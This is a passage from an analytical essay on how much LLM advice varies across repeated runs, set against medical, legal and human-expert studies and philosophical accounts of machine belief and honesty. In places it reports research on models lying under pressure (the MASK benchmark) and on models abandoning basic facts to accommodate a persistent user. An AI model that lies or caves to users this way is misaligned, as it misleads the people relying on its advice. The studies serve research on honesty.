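The content of the reviews varied more than the yes-or-no results suggest. Normand and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 by how well its problems and proposed actions matched the clinician's assessment. On average, a patient's best and worst runs were 0.55 apart. The automatic scorer contributed little to this gap, because its scores barely changed when it marked the same review again. So a model can flag a problem almost every time and still give different advice.

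The repeated runs also exposed a weakness in the human check. The clinician saw the model's review before judging the patient, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with it about whether there was a problem. Normand and colleagues calculate that a fresh run would have matched the clinician's verdicts only about 87.8% of the time, given how often the model changed its own findings. They treat the gap of 7.9 percentage points as a minimum estimate of how much the first review swayed the clinician. If they are right, a supervising doctor may endorse whichever answer the model randomly produces.

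### Fifty dilemmas, ten times each

Chandak and colleagues found much steadier models, even at a temperature of 1. They measured the variation in each model's ten answers to a dilemma by its *entropy*, which expresses how evenly a set of answers is split. If a share *p* of the answers goes one way and the rest go the other, the entropy is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0, and a 5–5 split has the maximum of 1. Entropy rises steeply with the first few differing answers, so a 9–1 split scores 0.47 and an 8–2 split 0.72. The woman's 14–6 split scores 0.88.

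Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of 0, meaning each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, did so on at least three-quarters. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the 50 dilemmas and was noticeably split on the other nine or so. The 25 doctors had a median entropy of 0.855, equivalent to the doctors splitting 18 to 7.

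The two medians measure different things, though. The models' entropy shows how much each model's answers to the same case varied. Each doctor answered each case only once, so the doctors' entropy shows how much they differed from one another, not whether any of them would have changed her mind.

The models' advice stayed consistent when Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose. About 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two courses, and the median entropy stayed at 0. Most answers mentioned reasons for both courses before settling on one, so the models did not reach the same conclusion by ignoring the other side.

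Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They put each of 60 short medical ethics dilemmas to five models three times at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all three times on every case it did not refuse. GPT-5 did so on 95% of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, also never changed its answer, but its stability is not evidence of careful judgment because it answered "no" five times in six, far more often than the others.

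### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the conflict between these results comes from the measures. Imagine a model with a stability of 95% on every question. The same model would get very different results under each of these tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of questions with any conflict among 20 answers, as in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 64% |
| Share of questions with three matching answers, as in Mitsuyama and colleagues | 86% |
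| Median entropy of ten answers, as in Chandak and colleagues | 0 |
| Share of pairs of answers that conflict | 9.5% |

This model would look less stable than Gemini 1.5 by the first test and perfectly stable by the third. The last measure is the most useful to patients because it gives the chance that two people with the same question get opposite advice. On that measure, Landon and colleagues' models gave opposite advice 25% of the time, and Mitsuyama and colleagues' models did so between 0% and 10% of the time. When Chandak and colleagues reran their original cases on three leading models, about 3% of the decisions changed.

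A real difference remains after this conversion, and temperature can't explain it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found many contradictions at temperature 0, where answers should vary least, while Chandak and colleagues found few at temperature 1.

The kind of question probably explains some of the difference. Landon and colleagues' cases were only a few lines long and left out many details, so a model could fill the gaps differently each time. Chandak and colleagues wrote their cases to rule out an obvious third option, make the decision hard to postpone, and state what the patient or family wanted. This leaves fewer gaps where an early random draw can change a model's reasoning. The legal questions gave plenty of facts but were designed so that the opposing arguments were equally strong.

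Newer models also seem to be steadier. Answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 varied on Landon and colleagues' cases, whereas those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly varied on Mitsuyama and colleagues' cases. But the studies tested different generations on different questions, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the models. Finding out would require testing current models on the 500 legal questions or the ulcer case.

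The woman's message is more like the ulcer case than Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas because, like a typical patient, she leaves out facts that matter, such as what her brain scan showed. A current chatbot's answers to her question would probably split less evenly than 14 to 6, but a 14 to 6 split would not be extraordinary. Even on the carefully written dilemmas, the typical model gave the same answer no more than eight times out of ten in nearly one case in five.

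### New words or new advice

A patient who asks a chatbot the same question twice will usually see different wording, which can make the chatbot seem less consistent than it is. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked five small models 100 consumer health questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 76% to 99% of the answers had unique wording. But answers to the same question scored 0.94 to 0.97 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, and Buskila concludes that the models were mostly paraphrasing themselves.

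That conclusion calls for caution, because almost any two texts on the same subject score high on this measure. In Buskila's study, the models' answers scored about 0.85 against reference answers from medical authorities, but a separate model that graded the answers for correctness and safety gave some models an average of less than 0.5 out of 1. "You should restart the anticoagulant" and "You should not restart the anticoagulant" differ by only one word, so they could score very high. To find out whether advice has changed, researchers have to extract the recommendation from each answer and compare the recommendations, as Landon and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues did.

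Rewording a question can also change a model's advice, even when answers aren't randomly sampled. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, given how ordinary people would understand a word in the policy. They asked about each of 138 scenarios in nine ways, such as "yes or no?", "no or yes?", and whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible replies instead of sampling answers, so every change came from the wording. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

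Most of these models were small, old or both, and some of the questions would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to all nine forms of the question in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but it gave the same answer to seven or eight of them in another 120. Three other models, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to stopped clocks, each gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in all 138 scenarios, whatever had happened to the policyholder.

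Recent models are less sensitive to rewording. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the sentences in their dilemmas that were relevant to the patient's values, fewer than 9% of three leading models' decisions changed, compared with 3% with no rewording. When they reversed what those sentences implied, 23% changed, so the models were responding more to the content of a case than to its phrasing.

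*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors and models on patients' descriptions reworded to sound more emotional or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. The doctors and models judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. On cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while that of five older models fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. But selecting those cases almost guarantees that the doctors look consistent. No doctor saw two versions of the same case, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewording would change an individual doctor's mind.

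### Experts who saw the same case twice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separated differences between people from one person's inconsistency in the 2021 book *Noise*, which is about unwanted variation in professional judgment. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Level noise* is a lasting difference in people's general tendency. One cardiologist restarts anticoagulants after a bleed more readily than her colleagues do.
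- *Pattern noise* is a lasting difference in how people respond to particular cases. Another cardiologist is no more cautious than average overall, but is unusually cautious about patients whose first bleed has no known cause.
- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person. A third would tell this woman to restart in the morning and to wait at the end of a long shift.

If the three kinds of noise are independent, their variances add up to the total variance in a group's judgments. Resampling a single model measures only something like occasion noise, which is also the only kind that affects two patients who ask the same chatbot. Two patients who consult different doctors are exposed to all three.

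To measure occasion noise, researchers have to show the same person the same case again without her recognising it, which most studies don't do. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. Differences in how lenient the doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together, which they cannot separate because no doctor judged the same item twice. That remainder must also include real differences in quality between AI answers.

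The same limitation applies to the comparison in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, by Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026). In a 2017 survey, 137 American doctors rated how likely they were to raise each of about a dozen preventive measures, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, with two invented patients. Avnat and colleagues gave the same survey to seven models and had each answer as 137 different invented doctors. The models' ratings varied much less. On a five-point scale, their median standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for the real doctors.

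Avnat and colleagues describe the models as more consistent after comparing differences between real doctors with a model's responses to different descriptions of a doctor. This comparison does not measure how often one doctor would change her own ratings. Short visits increased the variation among both doctors and models. The models rarely prioritized measures that divided the real doctors, particularly advice about diet, exercise or weight. Some of the models' uniformity therefore came from dropping options that many doctors would have raised.

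A few studies have retested experts on cases they had already judged. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Sara Jackson and colleagues had 49 American pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading 92% of the time on invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time on atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. Different pathologists agreed with one another on atypia almost as often, 43% of the time.

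In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints did not match. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", so examiners rarely reversed a firm conclusion.

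Estimates can be even less stable. Kahneman and three co-authors reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two days, their figures differed by 71% on average. They also cited a study in which pathologists rated the severity of biopsies twice, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.61.

The best-known evidence on judges concerns differences between them. *Noise* describes a survey in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 invented cases and all agreed to impose a prison term in only 3. Each judge decided each case once, so the survey doesn't show how many would have passed a different sentence on another day.

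An expert who repeats about 90% of her decisions contradicts herself in about 10% of pairs, about as often as DeepSeek-R1, the least stable model that Mitsuyama and colleagues tested. On hard borderline cases, pathologists changed their readings more often than even Landon and colleagues' models changed their recommendations. By this rough comparison, recent models are probably at least as repeatable as many human experts.

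But the experts were classifying images, using categories such as "atypia" or "inconclusive", while the models were choosing between two courses of action. The experts also did their two readings months apart and may have learned something in between, whereas a model is the same on the next run. Researchers had to wait that long so that the experts would not remember their first readings. The human figures therefore describe how much a doctor's judgment might vary across similar patients she has no reason to connect, and they overstate how often a patient would hear their own doctor change course without explanation.

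### Does variation mark the hard cases?

A model's answers vary somewhat more when a whole set of tasks is harder. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 16 models graded other models' answers twice. Their average agreement with themselves was 0.943 on an easier set and 0.911 on a harder one, though one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was equally consistent on both. If a model's answers split mainly on questions that professionals find hard, a company could resample every common question, send the ones with split answers to clinicians, and leave the rest to the chatbot.

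Among hard questions, how much a model's answers vary is almost unrelated to how much doctors disagree. Across Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas, the average correlation between the two was −0.005, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and no model exceeded 0.29. Any relation would have been hard to detect, because most models barely varied and all the cases were meant to be difficult. A set that included easy cases might show a stronger relation. The result still rules out relying on a model's variation to identify the cases that most divide doctors.

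The legal evidence supports the same conclusion. If hard questions caused the instability, all three of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models should have given unstable answers to the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the number expected by chance. But the correlations between the models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18, so most of the instability was specific to one model.

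Doctors' disagreement also reflects more than how difficult a question is. Borgohain and Mariathas found that when a health question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that doctors disagreed about an AI answer to it were about two and a half times as high. Real medical uncertainty, such as a lack of good evidence, made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but its effect suggests that looking for the cause of a split is more useful than counting the answers on each side. If the answers to the woman's message conflict, someone should first check what it left out.

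Screening by resampling would also miss many of the questions that most need a clinician. The doctors were split on nearly half of Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas, yet the models answered most of the 50 almost unanimously. Testing several models would catch some of the questions that testing one would miss. For Landon and colleagues' ulcer patient, all five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were to wait and all five of OpenEvidence's were to restart, so a company that tested only one of them would have seen no disagreement.

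## Whether there is one belief for the answer to express honestly

We judge a doctor's honesty by whether she tells patients what she believes. When a system gives five matching answers about a patient, it is easy to say what it thinks. But the woman's chatbot recommended restarting her blood thinner in 14 answers and waiting in 6, so it is unclear which belief any one answer should match.

The chatbot's belief might be its most common answer, a degree of confidence that matches how often it gives each answer, or the conclusion it reached in that particular conversation. The choice matters most to a patient who reads "wait". If the chatbot believes its most common answer, it has told her the opposite of what it believes. If it is 70% sure that restarting is right, the answer badly misstates its confidence. If what counts is the conclusion it reached in her conversation, the answer may be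 honest. This assumes that chatbots assert things, or do something close enough for honesty to apply.

### What would make a model's state a belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) finds it too quick to infer that a chatbot has beliefs because it seems to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Anyone who knows something also believes it, but a chatbot might carry information without knowing anything. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals.

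Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what else a state needs to be a belief. They answer that truth must be its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who works in a bank and imagines being head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. When a model is trained on text alone, the standard for its internal states is how well they help to predict the text. A false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. Later training can change the standard, because when human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth. Hofweber and colleagues argue that those states can then become beliefs.

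This would give the woman's chatbot beliefs about how often strokes happen, but perhaps not about what she should do. Raters can check whether it reports the trial's stroke rates correctly, and reward it if it does. But they can't check whether restarting is right for her, so they can reward only the recommendation they find more convincing.

### The most common answer

Suppose the chatbot believes that the woman should restart the drug, because that is what it usually recommends. The 14 answers are then sincere, but each of the 6 would in effect mean "You should wait, but I don't believe that", which has the same form as the sentences in Zheng and colleagues' study of Moore's paradox. The models in that study applied the rule that people should assert what they believe. When Robin, the invented pupil, held a belief that went against the evidence available to her, the models had her assert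 the belief. But we can't use the rule to find out what the models themselves believe.

A false or insincere statement isn't always a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie, uses a common definition, on which a liar states something she believes to be false and intends her hearer to accept it as true. A random draw doesn't supply that intention, so "wait" would be closer to a slip of the tongue, though the chatbot would probably go on to defend it.

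Researchers could check for insincerity by asking the chatbot about its answer afterwards. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after pressuring it to state falsehoods. They asked about its earlier statements in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies matched their own classification of the statements as lies or honest answers 83.6% of the time. If the woman's chatbot took back its advice to wait when asked in this way, that would suggest the advice went against what it believed. If it stood by the advice, the only evidence of insincerity would be in other conversations, which neither she nor the chatbot can see.

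Close splits are also a problem for this account. If a model recommends restarting 51% of the time, the other 49% of its answers are insincere on this account. If slightly rewording the question lowered the share to 49%, the model's belief would reverse and its other answers would become the sincere ones. The account is much more plausible where answers hardly vary. If a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France 999 times in 1,000 and Lyon once, it is reasonable to say that it believes the answer is Paris and that "Lyon" doesn't express its belief.

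### A degree of belief

People also believe things to a degree. If the woman's chatbot is 70% sure that she should restart, a flat "restart" overstates its confidence. A flat "wait" is worse, because it recommends the course that the chatbot considers less likely to be right. A doctor who was 70% sure of restarting and firmly told her patient to wait would be deceiving him. The honest answer in all 20 conversations would be a hedged one, such as "probably restart". Proposals to match how decisive an answer sounds to how often the model would repeat it are based on this reasoning.

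Hofweber and colleagues also give models degrees of belief, which they derive from the probabilities a model assigns to the next token. But people with a 70% belief don't behave like this chatbot. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely every day for ten days gives the same forecast each day, rather than announcing rain on seven days and dry weather on three. Likewise, a doctor who was 70% sure that restarting was right would recommend it to every patient with this history, unless something else about the patient changed her mind.

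The difference matters for *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from this view when they ask what in a language model could have a mind. An interpreter who attributes only 70% confidence in restarting to the chatbot would predict 20 recommendations to restart, or 20 hedged answers. To predict a split of 14 and 6, the interpreter has to add that the chatbot chooses its advice at random, with probabilities that match its confidence. The random choice then explains much of the behaviour that a belief would normally explain.

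Temperature makes the split an even less reliable measure of belief, because an engineer can change the split without giving the chatbot any evidence. Hofweber and colleagues can partly avoid this objection, because the model computes its internal probabilities before the software applies the temperature. They would still have to choose where in the answer to read the probability, because it can rise steeply while the model writes, as it did in Bigelow and colleagues' film question.

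### The conclusion of one conversation

We consider a doctor honest if she gives the opinion she has reached, even if she would have advised something else the next day. By the same standard, the chatbot's answer, whether "wait" or "restart", is honest if it matches what the reasoning in that conversation favoured. The answer would be dishonest if the reasoning favoured restarting but the chatbot recommended waiting, perhaps because the woman sounded afraid of the drug.

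This account fits the 6 answers better than calling them lies, but it only works if the model reaches a conclusion before it answers. If the model writes its recommendation straight away, the random sampling of the word "wait" may itself determine the conclusion. Every answer would then count as honest, because it would automatically match the conclusion.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can hold on to a choice they haven't written down. They told a model to secretly pick one item from a list of ten numbers or ten named things, then answer yes-or-no questions from a second model that was trying to guess it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, so that the question left no trace in the original game.

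In the conditions for which Luo and colleagues report a figure, the secret item changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games. GPT-4o's secret number changed on 43% of turns, yet its answers never contradicted one another. Anyone reading the game would have thought GPT-4o had a number in mind, but it had only given answers that fit its earlier ones. Random sampling doesn't explain most of these changes, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could.

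The advice to the woman may be similar. Each answer reads like a settled view, but the model may have formed that view only as it wrote. The comparison is limited, though, because no evidence favours one secret number over another, so the game tests memory of an arbitrary choice more than belief about the world. Asking for the number in a copy of the conversation may also prompt the model to choose a new one.

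Luo and colleagues partly reduced this instability by training an open 14-billion-parameter model to keep the probabilities it had given when first asked about its number. Changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%, although 95% of games still contained at least one. For advice, a simpler remedy is to have the model write out its reasoning first, so that someone can check whether its recommendation matches the conclusion it wrote down.

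### Whose belief it would be

These accounts also differ on who is speaking. The most common answer and the 70% both describe the model across many conversations, while a conclusion reached in one conversation belongs to something that may exist only in that conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation and distinct from both the model and the hardware. He attributes *quasi-beliefs* to chatbots, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs, whether or not they really do.

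Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the alternatives that Chalmers considered in 2025:

- **The model** is an abstract mathematical function. It doesn't change during a conversation as a speaker would, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it.
- **A physical instance** is a piece of hardware running the model. One conversation may pass from a server in New York to another in Texas, while a single chip may process several conversations at once.
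- **A virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. But a company may switch the conversation to a different model partway through.
- **A thread** is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

Chalmers takes the speaker to be the thread, so the woman's message sent 20 times would reach 20 speakers, none of which has contradicted itself. He accepts that a system may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where it behaves too inconsistently, but a thread that argues steadily for waiting is consistent enough to have one.

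If the model is the speaker instead, we need to know whether norms of reasoning apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an *irrational* person, who violates those norms by believing contradictory things, from an *arational* toaster, to which the norms don't apply. They conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. If these norms apply to the woman's chatbot, it would be irrational for it to believe both that she should restart and that she should wait. But it could coherently be 70% confident that she should restart and 30% confident that she should wait, so the split in its answers shows irrationality only if we assume that every answer expresses a full belief.

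Some philosophers doubt that even one conversation has a lasting speaker. Jonathan Birch argues that little connects one step of a conversation to the next apart from the transcript and the similarity of the model that processes it. He considers this too little to make a single speaker, and calls the speaker that users seem to meet a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward the results of its earlier processing, which contain much more than the transcript. They count 64,000 separate links to the 100 earlier positions when the open model Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token. They therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread, even when a company switches models during a conversation. The links could carry a choice that the model has not written down, but they seldom did in Luo and colleagues' game.

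Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, is wary of saying that simple chatbots literally have beliefs, since they cannot "participate fully in the human language game of truth". He prefers to say that they role-play an entity with beliefs. He writes that a model, viewed as a simulator, generates "a set of simulacra in superposition", or many possible characters at once. Some would advise the woman to restart and others to wait. Asking which advice the model believes would be like asking which of two characters an actor agrees with. We could call the answer "wait" true to the character, but not honest or dishonest.

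The verdicts on an unhedged answer to the woman are as follows:

| What counts as the belief | Who holds it | "Restart." | "Wait." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | The model | Honest | Contradicts the belief, but is a lie only with an intention to mislead |
| A 70% degree of belief in restarting | The model | Overstated | Recommends the course that the model thinks less likely to be right |
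| The conclusion of the conversation | The virtual instance or thread | Honest if the reasoning led there | Honest if the reasoning led there |

For the woman's question, the fairest way to decide whether an answer is a lie seems to be to compare it with the conclusion the system reached in that conversation. But honesty by this standard gives her much less than a doctor's honesty would, because a system could be honest in every conversation even if chance alone determined its conclusions.

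### A lie detector that needs a belief

MASK tests whether models contradict what they believe, so Ren and colleagues needed a working definition of belief. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples contains a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the fact had a yes-or-no answer. If all the neutral answers agreed, they treated that answer as the model's belief and counted a statement under pressure that contradicted it as a lie.

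If a model's neutral answers conflicted, Ren and colleagues recorded that it had no belief. They never counted such a case as a lie, because a lie has to contradict a belief. A model's honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of examples on which it lied, so evasive answers and missing beliefs don't lower the score.

MASK covers only verifiable facts, so it would exclude the woman's question, but we can still apply its rule to her chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answered each of the five neutral questions independently, with the same 70 to 30 split. All five answers would agree only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17). In the other 83% of tests, the chatbot would count as having no belief about restarting, which is a sensible alternative to choosing one for it. "Wait" would then be neither an honest report nor a lie, though it could still mislead the woman by sounding like a settled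 opinion.

The rule can also count a random change of answer as a lie. If the five answers happened to agree and the chatbot then answered once more under no pressure, the new answer would contradict the recorded belief about three times in ten. This would produce a false "lie" in about 5% of all tests. Increasing the number of neutral questions reduces this risk but leaves more cases with no recorded belief. Even a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would fail to give five matching answers in 23% of tests.

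More seriously, the honesty score favours models without stable beliefs. A program that answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would give five matching answers about 6% of the time. Its statement under pressure would contradict them in half of those cases, so it would score about 97% for honesty. The published results show a similar pattern. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of examples, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%. But Llama was openly honest on only 13.9%, compared with 47.6% for Claude. On the remaining 73%, Llama was evasive or had no consistent belief.

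To address this, Ren and colleagues ran a further analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. Models trained with more computing power still tended to lie more, but the relationship was weaker. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for studying beliefs in models at all. This is good evidence that larger models have steadier beliefs about well-documented facts, but it doesn't show that they form steadier opinions on questions like the woman's, which the evidence doesn't settle.

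Resampling can also reveal dishonesty that a single test misses. Ren and colleagues ran the same pressure prompt ten times and counted an example against a model if it lied even once. GPT-4o's rate of lying rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. In these cases the model's neutral answers agreed with each other, but it contradicted them under pressure in some runs and not in others. Calling such a model honest or dishonest describes how often it lies, even though any single run can be plainly one or the other.

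### Settled beliefs under pressure

A model can give the same answer in every new conversation and still abandon it when a user challenges it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose most of these claims because giving one up would force a person to revise many other beliefs. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

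Over 20 turns, the researchers appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model can know anything it learned only from training data, and exploited the models' earlier concessions, but they gave no new evidence about the claims. All the October models endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment, typically after 3 to 8 turns. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to arguments about whether they really knew anything.

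The study counts a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model that gave way at some turn 10% of the time would therefore be counted as giving way there 41% of the time. Sokol and colleagues had expected a core belief to survive an argument that its holder can't answer, just as someone can still believe she has hands after failing to refute a clever sceptic. The models' commitments didn't reliably survive such arguments, but the study didn't put people through the same dialogue, so it doesn't show that they would have done better.

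For settled facts, a model's most common answer in neutral conversations is a better standard of honesty than whatever belief a particular conversation has led it to. In one dialogue, the user asked a DeepSeek model to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us", and it ended its reply with "The Earth is flat." Under the conversation-specific standard, this might count as honest, even though the same model had rejected the claim at the start and would presumably reject it in a new conversation. Sokol and colleagues allow that such a reply may only accommodate the user, without changing what the model represents as true.

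The standard for honesty therefore seems to depend on the question. If the woman pleads for permission to stay off the drug and the chatbot then describes the trial differently, the change shows that it gave in to her, because its neutral answers about the trial's results should be stable. If only its recommendation changes from "restart" to "wait", one conversation can't show whether it gave in to her or would have recommended waiting anyway.

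### Honesty as a rule for developers

Developers who want honest models face the same choice of what to measure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends the models behind its products to behave. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, sets out a character and values. Both documents concern something that many conversations share, either a model or a character.

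Beckmann and Butlin think the mind in a language model could be such a character, or *persona*. They propose two versions of this idea, one tying the persona to a single virtual instance and the other to the model. A persona shared across conversations would explain why users feel they meet the same Claude each time. But it consists mainly of dispositions, such as being careful or frank, and a careful and frank adviser could still reach either conclusion about the woman. Training a model to have an honest character therefore wouldn't by itself make its 20 answers agree.

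A developer could require that each recommendation match the reasoning that led to it. An auditor could check this in a single conversation if the reasoning is visible, and all 20 answers to the woman might pass. The developer could also require that the chatbot sound no more certain than its repeated answers to the same question justify. An auditor would then have to ask her question repeatedly, and an unqualified "restart" or "wait" would fail.

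## Whether everyone with the same question should get the same answer

A chatbot could be honest in every conversation and still tell one patient to restart a blood thinner and another with the same history to wait. Some people think both patients are owed the same answer. Others worry about the effects of one system giving everybody the same answer.

### Like cases and undisclosed draws

The most familiar argument for uniformity is that we should treat like cases alike. It is strongest in court. If two people commit the same offence in the same circumstances and only one goes to prison, that person can fairly complain even if the law allowed either sentence, because a sentence binds whoever receives it. Medical advice, by contrast, leaves the decision to the patient, and two patients with the same history may have good reason to decide differently if one is more afraid of a stroke and the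 other of a second bleed.

Such differences could justify different advice, but they don't justify the variation in the chatbot's answers. Both patients sent the same message and neither mentioned her fears, so those fears can't have affected which answer each patient randomly received.

Suppose the two patients also have the same fears, and restarting is better for both. The one who is told to wait has received bad advice, and it would have been just as bad if everyone else had received it too. Unequal advice is therefore mainly a sign that someone got the worse answer, or that the two courses were too close to justify a firm answer either way. The inequality does harm of its own when the people who get different answers have to deal with each other. If a landlord and a tenant ask the same chatbot whether a clause in their lease is enforceable, and each gets the answer they hoped for, they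 may go to court over something they would otherwise have settled.

A second argument is that nobody's treatment should depend on a draw they don't know about. In court, disclosing the draw isn't enough, because a litigant who learns that chance decided her case is still bound by the result. Judge Shull tossed his coin in front of both parents, and the toss was still wrong. Patients sometimes accept a draw, as those in the PRESTIGE-AF trial did, but they agree to it beforehand, and doctors record what happens to them so that later patients benefit. Neither is true of the chatbot's draw. Telling the woman about the 70 to 30 split would remove much of the objection, because she could then treat both courses as open.

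Advice differs less from a binding decision when people usually follow it. Suppose 90% of patients follow the chatbot's advice. Of all pairs of patients with this history, 42% get opposite advice, and in 81% of those pairs both patients follow it. About 34% of all pairs would therefore make opposite choices because of chance. If a hospital let the chatbot's answer determine who got the drug, the advice would in effect be a binding decision.

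### Asking again for a preferred answer

Varying answers also let people keep asking until they hear what they want. If the woman would rather stay off the drug, she needs 3.3 attempts on average to get "wait", and she has an 83% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts. A litigant who could replace her judge until she won would defeat her opponent regardless of the evidence. The woman has no opponent and can already refuse the drug without anyone's approval, so asking again gives her no new power, though it may make her falsely confident if she remembers only the answer she liked.

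Variation in answers is more harmful when someone uses the advice to persuade others. An employer could keep asking a chatbot whether a dismissal is lawful until one of the answers is yes, then show only that answer to the company's board.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss a similar problem in hiring. When firms rank applicants differently, people who send more applications tend to get better matches, and those who can send more tend to be wealthier. When all firms share one ranking, extra applications don't help. Asking a chatbot again costs almost nothing, so money matters less here, but people who know that answers vary have an advantage over people who trust the first one. Stable answers would only partly remove that advantage, because users could still reword the question, argue, or try another chatbot.

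### One set of priorities for everyone

A doctor's mistakes and preferences affect only her own patients, but when one model advises a million patients, its preferences affect all of them. Chandak and colleagues estimated these preferences. They recorded how the two options in each of their 50 dilemmas bore on four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then calculated which weights on those values best explained each model's choices.

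Autonomy had a weight of 43.7% in the doctors' pooled choices but only 6.1% to 12.8% in the choices of GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of individual doctors. The exact weights are uncertain, because when other doctors reassessed which values each option served, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values. Three of the four outlying models were still the furthest from the doctors.

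A doctor who gave so little weight to patients' wishes would affect her own patients, who could consult another doctor. Chandak and colleagues point out that patient-facing chatbots have no equivalent of second opinions or discussion within a care team. They found no evidence that priorities varied less among models than among doctors, but a patient usually uses only the model that her hospital or app provides. Asking that model again is a poor substitute for consulting another doctor, since most of these models rarely changed their recommendations.

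Uniform advice can be risky even when it is sound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) raises the question of what happens when many people adopt the same individually acceptable recommendation. Its evidence comes from programming contests, where AI assistants appeared to standardise code style but not the general approach, so uniformity in one respect need not spread to others. For a legal example, suppose a chatbot put the same reasonable clause into 10,000 leases. If a court later struck it down, all 10,000 would be affected at once, whereas only some would be affected if lawyers had used several reasonable clauses.

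### Why jobs and kidneys differ from advice

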